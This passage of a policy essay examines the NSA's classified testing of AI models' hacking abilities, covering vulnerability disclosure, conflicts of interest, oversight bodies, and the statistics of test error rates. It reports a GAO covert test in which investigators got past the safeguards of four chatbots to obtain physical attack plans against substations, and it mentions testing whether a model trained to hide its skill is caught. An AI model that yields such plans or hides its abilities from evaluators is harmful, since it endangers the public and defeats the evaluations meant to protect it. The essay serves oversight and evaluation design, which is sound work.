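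A confidentiality agreement makes the answer less clear. The exception for nondisclosure agreements is for flaws that an agency buys, typically from a seller who wants to sell the same flaw to others. A developer that lends a model isn't selling a flaw in another company's relay. But Order 14409 provides for nondisclosure terms on access, and a broadly written contract might treat everything the model produces during the test as confidential. The NSA could then say that it wasn't free to warn the manufacturer. Developers could prevent this by adding a clause that lets either side report flaws in other companies' products. The public doesn't know whether any agreement includes such a clause.

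In Britain, the equities process applies to flaws that the intelligence agencies discover. AISI isn't one of them, so if it found the relay flaw on its own, it could presumably go straight to the manufacturer. If it told the NCSC, the flaw might still be exempt, because the NCSC says that "anything reported to us is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed", according to SecurityWeek. But the NCSC was describing how outsiders can report flaws, and it isn't clear that the promise covers a government body working with the NCSC on a joint test. If an NCSC employee found the flaw during such a test, the flaw might have to go through the equities process.

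The number of flaws is also a problem. A single test that found 390 serious flaws would yield ten times as many as the US process disclosed in all of 2023. The board would have to judge each one within days, and the agencies would have to revisit every flaw they kept. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the process must change to handle the many flaws AI will find. Overworked officials could otherwise accept whatever the agency that found a flaw recommended, so that the agency would in effect decide for itself, much as the NSA did before 2014.

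### Keeping flaws found in a test

The NSA has a clear motive to keep some of the flaws a model finds to itself, because a flaw found while testing US defences might also be useful against foreign networks. DiMolfetta relayed a *New York Times* report from August 2026 that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally, both to test defences on US military networks and to find out how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

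The government keeps some flaws secret for a time, as it did with EternalBlue and the ten reconsidered flaws, and it may become more willing to do so. Jason Healey of Columbia University, a former cybersecurity strategist at CISA, told Zetter Zero Day that he could imagine the second Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them.

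However, a flaw found by a commercial model is hard to keep secret, since customers can repeat the search after the model's release. By withholding it, the NSA would accept a risk to American networks in return for perhaps a few months of intelligence. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse now offers another route to disclosure, reporting confirmed flaws to manufacturers through a platform that CISA already used, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

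No public rule seems to require the NSA to send Gold Eagle the flaws it finds in AI tests. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also helps run the clearinghouse, so companies might reasonably want a promise like the NCSC's before reporting flaws to it. Nobody has shown that the NSA has withheld a flaw found in an AI evaluation. But it has a strong motive to, there is a precedent, and outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

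### Setting a threshold for a tool the agency wants

The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, two sources told Axios, although the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. At the time, Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to the model. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to "all the models", which could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. He didn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

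The agency is also preparing to use such models more widely. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing *Politico*, reported that Rudd set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to work out how to run commercial models on their most secret networks. The AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, and a Cyber Command officer leads the effort. So although the centre sits in the defensive directorate, its work isn't separate from offensive operations.

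This interest could push the threshold up or down. A lower threshold would cover more models and give the government more chances to examine them before release, while a higher one would spare a useful supplier from a label that might lead to tighter restrictions on its model. A presidential directive in June told the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay, which gives the NSA another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

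But the NSA doesn't need the label to get a model, since it had Mythos before the order. It also doesn't control policy alone. The White House cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5 in June, and the director has to consult other officials about the threshold. An agency that plans to rely on a model also has good reason to measure the model's abilities accurately.

That last point supports the NSA's measurements better than its threshold. Testing can establish as fact that a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but whether the threshold should be 50 or 70 depends on how much risk to accept and who will bear it. The NSA has no special expertise in how much risk a rural water company can tolerate. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, noted that the criteria won't go through the public comment that usually precedes a federal standard, so the company won't get to say what it can tolerate.

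### Hiding tasks that reveal the agency's methods

A realistic test of an AI attacker might include techniques that the NSA itself uses. The list of targets could also be sensitive. If the benchmark contained an exact copy of a controller common in Iranian plants but rare in American ones, anyone who saw it could guess that the United States was interested in attacking those plants. Siemens had to answer similar suspicions after its test at Idaho National Laboratory.

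Besides withholding scores and methods, the agency might leave its best techniques out of the test, because a developer's staff could see them in the prompts or too many officials from other agencies would learn about them. The test would then be easier to run but less realistic, and a model that was good at those techniques could be judged harmless.

The evidence for either problem is indirect, because the benchmark is secret. When senators asked Rudd about openness, he said agencies should share as much as they could "without compromising sources and methods". The principle is sensible, but the agency itself decides which disclosures would compromise its sources and methods.

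The NSA could reduce the conflict by running a copy of the model on its own classified computers. The developer would then never see the prompts, so the agency would have less reason to leave tasks out. It could also base tasks on techniques that foreign attackers are known to use, which would protect its own methods and probably be more relevant to American utilities. AISI could publish its Zero Energy scores despite the NCSC's involvement, though the NCSC may have held back techniques that would have made the range more realistic.

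### Influencing which partners get a model first

The NSA helps design the framework under Order 14409, so it can influence which trusted partners get a covered model early, and its priorities aren't the same as the public's.

Rudd's answers suggest which partners the NSA might favour. When he described its defensive work, he concentrated on national security systems and defence contractors. When asked about other commercial networks, he said that several federal departments, including the NSA, had a role in protecting them. Given those duties, the NSA could properly recommend an aircraft manufacturer ahead of a water company.

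Foreign manufacturers raise a more troubling possibility. Suppose a European company makes relays for both Northfield and a power company in a hostile country. With early access, the manufacturer could find and fix flaws that the NSA was exploiting abroad. The NSA would therefore have a reason to suggest another partner, and Northfield would be less safe without knowing why. Ropes & Gray raised a commercial version of the problem, that the framework might create a tier of companies with privileged access to the best models.

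There is no public evidence that the NSA has steered access in this way. The order says that early access should help protect critical infrastructure, and developers can also propose partners. Developers chose partners before the order too. Anthropic picked the organisations that first received Mythos Preview and announced only 12 of them. One of Axios' sources said the NSA was among the unannounced ones. Private selection was hardly transparent either, but Anthropic has no foreign intelligence mission that depends on some products staying vulnerable.

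### What a civilian tester might get wrong

The best argument for involving these agencies is that they know how real attacks work. A tester without that experience might overrate a model that takes over an undefended network so conspicuously that any competent security team would stop it. The same tester might underrate a model that finds ordinary passwords and keeps its access undetected for months, although a foreign government preparing to sabotage a power grid might value that ability.

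Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could help with hacking and defence, Nextgov/FCW reported. They surely need it, because foreign governments will use similar models and the NSA can't advise on defending military networks without knowing what those models can do. Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. The NSA can have early access and contribute its knowledge without setting the threshold.

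In 2018 Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, made a stronger argument for combining the missions. He said that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to them. Levy was defending his own organisation, but the experience of the Department of Homeland Security gives his argument some support. The department had to let the offensive agencies decide what to share with it, so a fully separate defender may know less, even if it is more independent.

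Levy's argument is about who takes part in deciding what to do about a flaw. It doesn't show that the same agency should judge commercial AI models, because an outside institute can ask intelligence experts to review its tests and still control the scoring.

### The British arrangement compared

AISI is part of a civilian department and works with the NCSC in roughly that way. GCHQ can disagree with a result, but it doesn't set an official threshold for AISI to apply. Britain has therefore largely avoided the second conflict. It has also reduced the third, because AISI can publish a score without revealing anything about GCHQ's methods.

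The separation doesn't extend to model access. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through AISI. A civilian institute's early access can therefore also serve an intelligence agency. That may well be useful for defence, but a developer that gives AISI a model should ask whether GCHQ may use it for operations and whether GCHQ may keep secret the flaws it finds. The published British equities process doesn't cover the use of models in operations. GCHQ may also be able to influence who else gets a model early by privately advising AISI or the developer.

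Before June 2026 the US arrangement was closer to Britain's, because CAISI and the NSA were supposed to run complementary tests and could have caught each other's mistakes. The government could restore much of that balance without moving the NSA's defenders into a new agency. CAISI could run its own cyber test and publish the score, and the NSA could add classified tasks and explain privately where it thought the public score was misleading.

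Such an arrangement would still depend on what the intelligence agency chose to tell the civilian one. If the NCSC knew that a foreign group had learned to get past a particular safety controller, but GCHQ used the same technique, AISI might never hear about it. AISI's industrial range would then leave out that technique, and AISI would in good faith publish a score for an attack that was less realistic than its staff believed.

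## Who can check a secret assessment

The public can't check the NSA's classified test of AI models, so people have to rely on someone outside the agency who can see the results. Congressional committees, inspectors general, auditors and cleared scientists might all be able to check it, but none of them appears to have published a review of a classified AI evaluation. Two older cases about the US power grid are useful comparisons. The government kept a finished report secret for years in one case, and a restricted analysis reached the newspapers in the other.

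### Five years to publish a grid report

The National Research Council carries out studies for the US national academies of science and engineering. In autumn 2004, one of its committees began a study for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of how terrorists might attack the power grid. The committee finished in autumn 2007, and the Council hoped to publish the report by the end of that year. Under the contract, however, DHS first had to review the report for classification, and in August 2008 it classified the entire document, according to the foreword of *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012).

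The committee believed the report contained nothing restricted. It had gathered its information from public sources and had stayed vague about some weaknesses to avoid writing a "cookbook" for terrorists. The Council asked DHS for the guidance behind its decision but never received it. In August 2010 the Council formally requested a new review, and two years later DHS cleared everything except several pages. The report came out in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012) pointed out that it had been meant for the public all along.

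DHS could use the report while it was secret, and the secrecy didn't prevent the report's most concrete result. The foreword credits the report with helping the department focus its research on a "recovery transformer", a temporary spare that utilities could install quickly if an attack destroyed many large transformers. Ordinary replacements can take months or years because manufacturers often build them to order. By the time the report was published, DHS and the power industry were already developing and testing a recovery transformer, according to the National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012).

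People outside the department lost more from the secrecy. The committee had recommended that the federal government pay for trial assessments of how cities, counties and states would cope with a long blackout, then help other places do their own. Local officials couldn't act on the recommendation or lobby for the money while the report was secret, though some may have had the same idea independently.

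The material on computer security probably aged worst. The committee met in 2005 and 2006, before the Aurora test and the discovery of Stuxnet. When the report finally appeared, Control Global's *The National Research Council report on Terrorism and the Electric Grid* described it as a comprehensive look at grid security "as known prior to 2007". Stabroek News' *Report warns US electricity grid vulnerable to attack* (2012) said the potential for cyber attacks had arguably risen sharply in the meantime. The physical findings held up better, since large transformers were still hard to replace. A finding about what an AI model can do would go out of date much faster than the computer security or physical findings.

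### The nine-substation analysis

In early 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, then chairman of FERC, told his staff to identify the grid's most critical substations and simulate what would happen if they failed. He later told investigators that he wanted to check the Council's report and a similar one from 1981. He and his staff presented the results to industry and federal officials, and 103 people from industry signed nondisclosure agreements.

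The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2014 that attacks on just nine substations could cause cascading outages in all three main U.S. power networks (Associated Press, *Gov’t says report on power grid threats mishandled*, 2014). The newspaper didn't name the substations (Medill, *Senators fret over security of electric grid*, 2014).

In April 2014, the Department of Energy's inspector general warned in *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* that at least one FERC presentation should have been classified from the start. Four months later, the department's classification officials decided that the analysis was unclassified, partly because it rested on "highly unlikely assumptions". The analysis assumed that the targeted power stations were running at their peak, that every relevant safety system had failed and that nobody could restore the substations. Even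 then, the grid would have broken into separate islands of power rather than going completely dark.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) published these assumptions ten months after the newspaper story. It also reported that both experts behind the April warning had changed their minds when FERC's staff gave them more information.

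The assumptions make the nine-substation claim much less alarming, but the people who described them had a reason to play down the analysis. Officials thought classifying the analysis would prevent FERC from discussing it with utilities, and FERC staff told the reviewers that the scenarios were "hypothetical". The Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* concluded in 2015 that the inspector general's findings seemed to discredit the analysis, but that experts still disagreed about the actual risk.

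How much the leak improved security is unclear. On 7 March 2014, about a month after the first press reports, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for protecting important substations from physical attack. But the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) traces the order mainly to a rifle attack on a California substation in April 2013 and to pressure from Congress. The leak may have added to that pressure. It also contributed to more secrecy. The Energy Department's reviewers advised FERC to seek a law protecting such information, and Congress gave CEII its own exemption the following year.

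### Who has access, and to what

To check the NSA's benchmark, an outside body would need access to secret material, staff who understand that material, and some freedom to publish. Each body in the table lacks at least one of these.

| Body | Access to secret material | Technical staff | Independence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US congressional intelligence committees | Broad, because agencies must by law keep them informed | Few specialists | Separate from the agencies, but members have party loyalties | None for a particular finding |
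| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records, though its leaders can block some inquiries on security grounds | Mostly auditors and investigators | Part of the agency; the president can dismiss many of them | Generally for unclassified reports |
| GAO | Most agencies' records, but weaker access to intelligence | A science and technology team | Works for Congress | Publishes most reports but can restrict sensitive ones |
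| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Secret material, though ministers can withhold some | Small staff | Members of Parliament whom the prime minister nominates | Annual report, without sensitive parts |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Records needed for inspections | Inspectors and a technology advisory panel | A serving or former senior judge | Annual report, without sensitive parts |
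| Cleared scientific panels | Whatever the sponsor provides | Leading specialists | Outside experts, but the sponsor pays | None if the sponsor classifies the report |

The FERC case illustrates the second column. The inspector general could read officials' emails but had to rely on the department's experts for technical judgement, and their first answer didn't last. An inspector general reviewing the NSA's benchmark might have to ask the NSA's own staff whether the tasks were realistic.

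The congressional intelligence committees have the best access. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, evidently heard something about Mythos from the NSA's director in June, but hearing about a result doesn't verify it. Warner said Mythos had broken into classified systems, while an official told the Associated Press that it had only found vulnerabilities in them. Someone with the test records could quickly have settled which account was right.

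In Britain, the commissioner checks how GCHQ decides whether to disclose software flaws, but that role doesn't require him to check a model's score. The Intelligence and Security Committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, so it isn't an obvious reviewer for AISI, which belongs to a civilian department. The lack of an obvious reviewer matters less while AISI publishes scores that anyone can question, but it would matter a great deal if AISI classified its industrial tests.

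GAO has come closest to examining an official AI evaluation. In December 2024 it reviewed 17 federal assessments of the risks AI posed to critical infrastructure, though these were written assessments rather than tests of a model. FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says* reports that none measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was. GAO attributed the gaps partly to a 90-day deadline and to DHS's instructions. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity* lists a study that GAO's technologists began in May 2026 on how AI affects cyber attack and defence.

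Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that Order 14409 gives GAO no role and doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. The order does omit both, but an executive order can't take away powers that GAO and congressional committees have under other laws, so they can still ask for the benchmark. Without a reporting requirement, though, someone has to think to ask, and keep asking if the agencies are slow to answer.

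### What Congress asked in 2026

Budd (2026) wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June, about two weeks after the press reported the halt to CAISI's assessments. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He defended publication mainly on commercial grounds, arguing that CAISI's reports helped American researchers and companies, including by warning them about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

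In the letter, Budd didn't set a deadline for a reply or ask how accurate the classified benchmark was. There appears to be no public answer to the letter or to the questions that members of Congress have asked about the halt since August.

Officials can ignore letters like these with little consequence. A committee can go further by holding a hearing, issuing a subpoena or making part of an agency's budget depend on a report. At a briefing in spring 2026, lawmakers watched a demonstration of how people could use commercial AI tools to plan terrorist attacks, according to a news report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website. The demonstration may have persuaded them to take the subject seriously, but they couldn't learn from it how often a model fails.

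### GAO's covert tests

GAO could run its own test rather than rely on another agency's. In spring 2026, without the developers' knowledge, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, had requested the report.

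The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Safeguards on all four responded with measures such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

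One grid plan involved a drone and the other firearms, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that both involved drones, but Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) supports the Cybernews account. Both plans were for physical attacks on substations. The tests didn't involve hacking a control system, so they provide no evidence about whether a chatbot could get from a utility's office network to its circuit breakers.

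GAO withheld its prompts, its methods of getting past the safeguards, some details of the plans and the name of the chatbot that produced each one. Because all four chatbots had failed, leaving out the names concealed less than it would have if one had passed. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the agency had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the findings at all.

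The published part was detailed enough for the companies to dispute. Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. This is a serious limitation because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together.

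The chatbots also produced some inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers in some answers, and proposed one date that didn't match the event it was meant to coincide with. GAO consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans, but for safety reasons it didn't test every instruction.

GAO also accepted that it had run too few tests for statistical significance. It tested each chatbot once, and by the method used earlier for AISI's scores, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. The results are good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but weak evidence of how often they would. OpenAI said that its newer GPT-6 Astra generally refused more often when it replayed requests from the tests, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked this.

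Because GAO used commercial accounts, no developer could refuse access or delay the next model in retaliation for a bad result. CAISI doesn't have that protection when it asks for an unreleased model. But GAO could test only models already on sale, with their safeguards on, so it can't use this method to warn utilities before a model is released.

### What a bare verdict is worth

GAO published enough for readers to see why its result was uncertain. A classified test might produce only one public sentence, such as "this model exceeds the threshold". Outsiders would need to know how often the test is wrong to judge how much they can learn from that sentence.

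Suppose Northfield Electric, the invented utility, thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it could take over a substation like Northfield's. The NSA then announces that the model has tested positive. To interpret the announcement, Northfield needs to know the test's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models it labels dangerous, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless models it clears.

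Imagine 100 models, of which 30 are dangerous. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the test flags 27 of the dangerous models and 7 of the 70 harmless ones. A flagged model is therefore dangerous in 27 cases out of 34, or 79%. If both figures are 60%, the test flags 18 dangerous models and 28 harmless ones, and the chance is only 39%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the probability after a positive result is

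*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance the model is dangerous after a positive result | Chance the model is dangerous after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 5% |
| 60% | 90% | 72% | 16% |
| 90% | 60% | 49% | 7% |
| 60% | 60% | 39% | 22% |

A positive result from the worst test raises Northfield's estimate only from 30% to 39%, which might not justify much new spending. Northfield should probably act at once if the result came from the best test, but the announcement would have the same wording in either case.

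Specificity matters more when Northfield is deciding whether to believe an alarm, and sensitivity matters more when it is deciding whether to be reassured when a model passes.

Some errors come from running too few attempts. Suppose a dangerous model takes over the substation in 30% of attempts, and a model that Northfield classifies as harmless, despite some risk, does so in 10%. The NSA runs ten attempts and flags any model that succeeds at least three times. By the binomial formula, the test has a sensitivity of about 62% and a specificity of about 93%. With 30 attempts and a threshold of six successes, the sensitivity rises to about 92% and the specificity stays the same. A model that passes the shorter test has a 15% chance of being dangerous, compared with 3% for the longer test.

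The number of attempts therefore matters a lot to Northfield, and it's hard to see how an attacker could use that number. But more attempts wouldn't help if the benchmark left out industrial equipment.

The NSA may not know its own error rates, because nobody can be certain which models could take over a real substation. The agency could still estimate those rates by testing older models whose abilities are well known, or by training a capable model to hide its skill and seeing whether the testers notice. An uncertain estimate would be more useful to Northfield than none.

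### Five ways to improve the check

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors to check the AI evaluations. The assessors would come from federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, already supports teams from such centres in assessing military cyber defences.

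The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. Time could be the harder problem, since a ten-day review would take a third of the government's 30 days with an unreleased model. The assessors could avoid most of that delay by checking the benchmark once or twice a year instead of checking every result. A more basic objection is that these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would have no stake in a developer's success but might be reluctant to embarrass their sponsor. The proposal would be stronger if the assessors also reported to Congress.

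Public summaries would help people without clearances check an assessment. For each model, the NSA could publish the number of attempts, the success rate with its margin of error, the kinds of target and the best available estimate of the test's error rates. In 2018, GAO published a comparable report on cyber weaknesses that testers had found in military weapons systems. In one example, an unnamed weapons programme needed months to install patches due within three weeks (The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018)).

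Most of the cost would be staff time for writing summaries and clearing them for release. Extra attempts might be fairly cheap. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so 20 more at that price would cost about $3,400, not counting staff and equipment. The main objection is that a summary can mislead if it omits an important detail. The "nine substations" result was much more frightening without the assumption that every relevant safety system had failed. The NSA would therefore have to include its main assumptions. It would also have to publish summaries for models that passed as well as those that failed, because otherwise nobody could tell what the lack of a summary meant.

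An agency could instead publish the scores but withhold the test data, as AISI largely does. This protects attack methods and stops developers from training on the answers. The agency would have to keep writing new tasks as old ones leaked or became too easy, which could be expensive for industrial targets. Outsiders also couldn't check the tasks for mistakes. AISI disclosed that a badly configured router had given models a shortcut through Zero Energy, but readers could not have discovered this themselves. Letting a few outsiders with security clearance inspect the hidden tasks would partly solve this problem.

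A second team could instead repeat the test without knowing the first team's result. The grid standards that followed FERC's March 2014 order use a version of this idea. A company that owns important transmission lines has to identify its critical substations, and an independent third party has to verify the assessment. If the two disagree, NERC asks the company to explain. The details stay confidential, but NERC has reported that by February 2018 it had audited about 45% of the companies with critical facilities and found no major failures.

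For AI tests, a second team would nearly double the cost and would need its own time with the model. Agreement between teams is strong evidence only if each team's test is reasonably accurate. Starting from Northfield's 30%, two positive results from independent tests with 90% sensitivity and specificity raise the probability to 97%. Two positive results from 60% tests raise it only to 49%, less than one positive result from a 90% test would. If both teams used the same simulated substation, they could make the same mistake, so the second result would add even less. CAISI or a national laboratory would be a better second team if it built its own target.

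The government could also set a date for releasing results. For example, a success rate might stay secret until the model went on sale, and fuller records might come out a year later. Reviewing old files would take staff time, and some of the contents would be out of date. If AISI is right that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, that length grows almost sixfold in a year. But a working attack on an old controller might be just as dangerous a year later, so attack methods shouldn't be released automatically on that date.

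Officials could still delay the release. DHS took four years to reverse its decision on the Council's report, and it never provided the guidance behind that decision. A rule would at least make delay more work than publication if it released each score automatically unless a named official explained to Congress in writing why the score had to stay secret.
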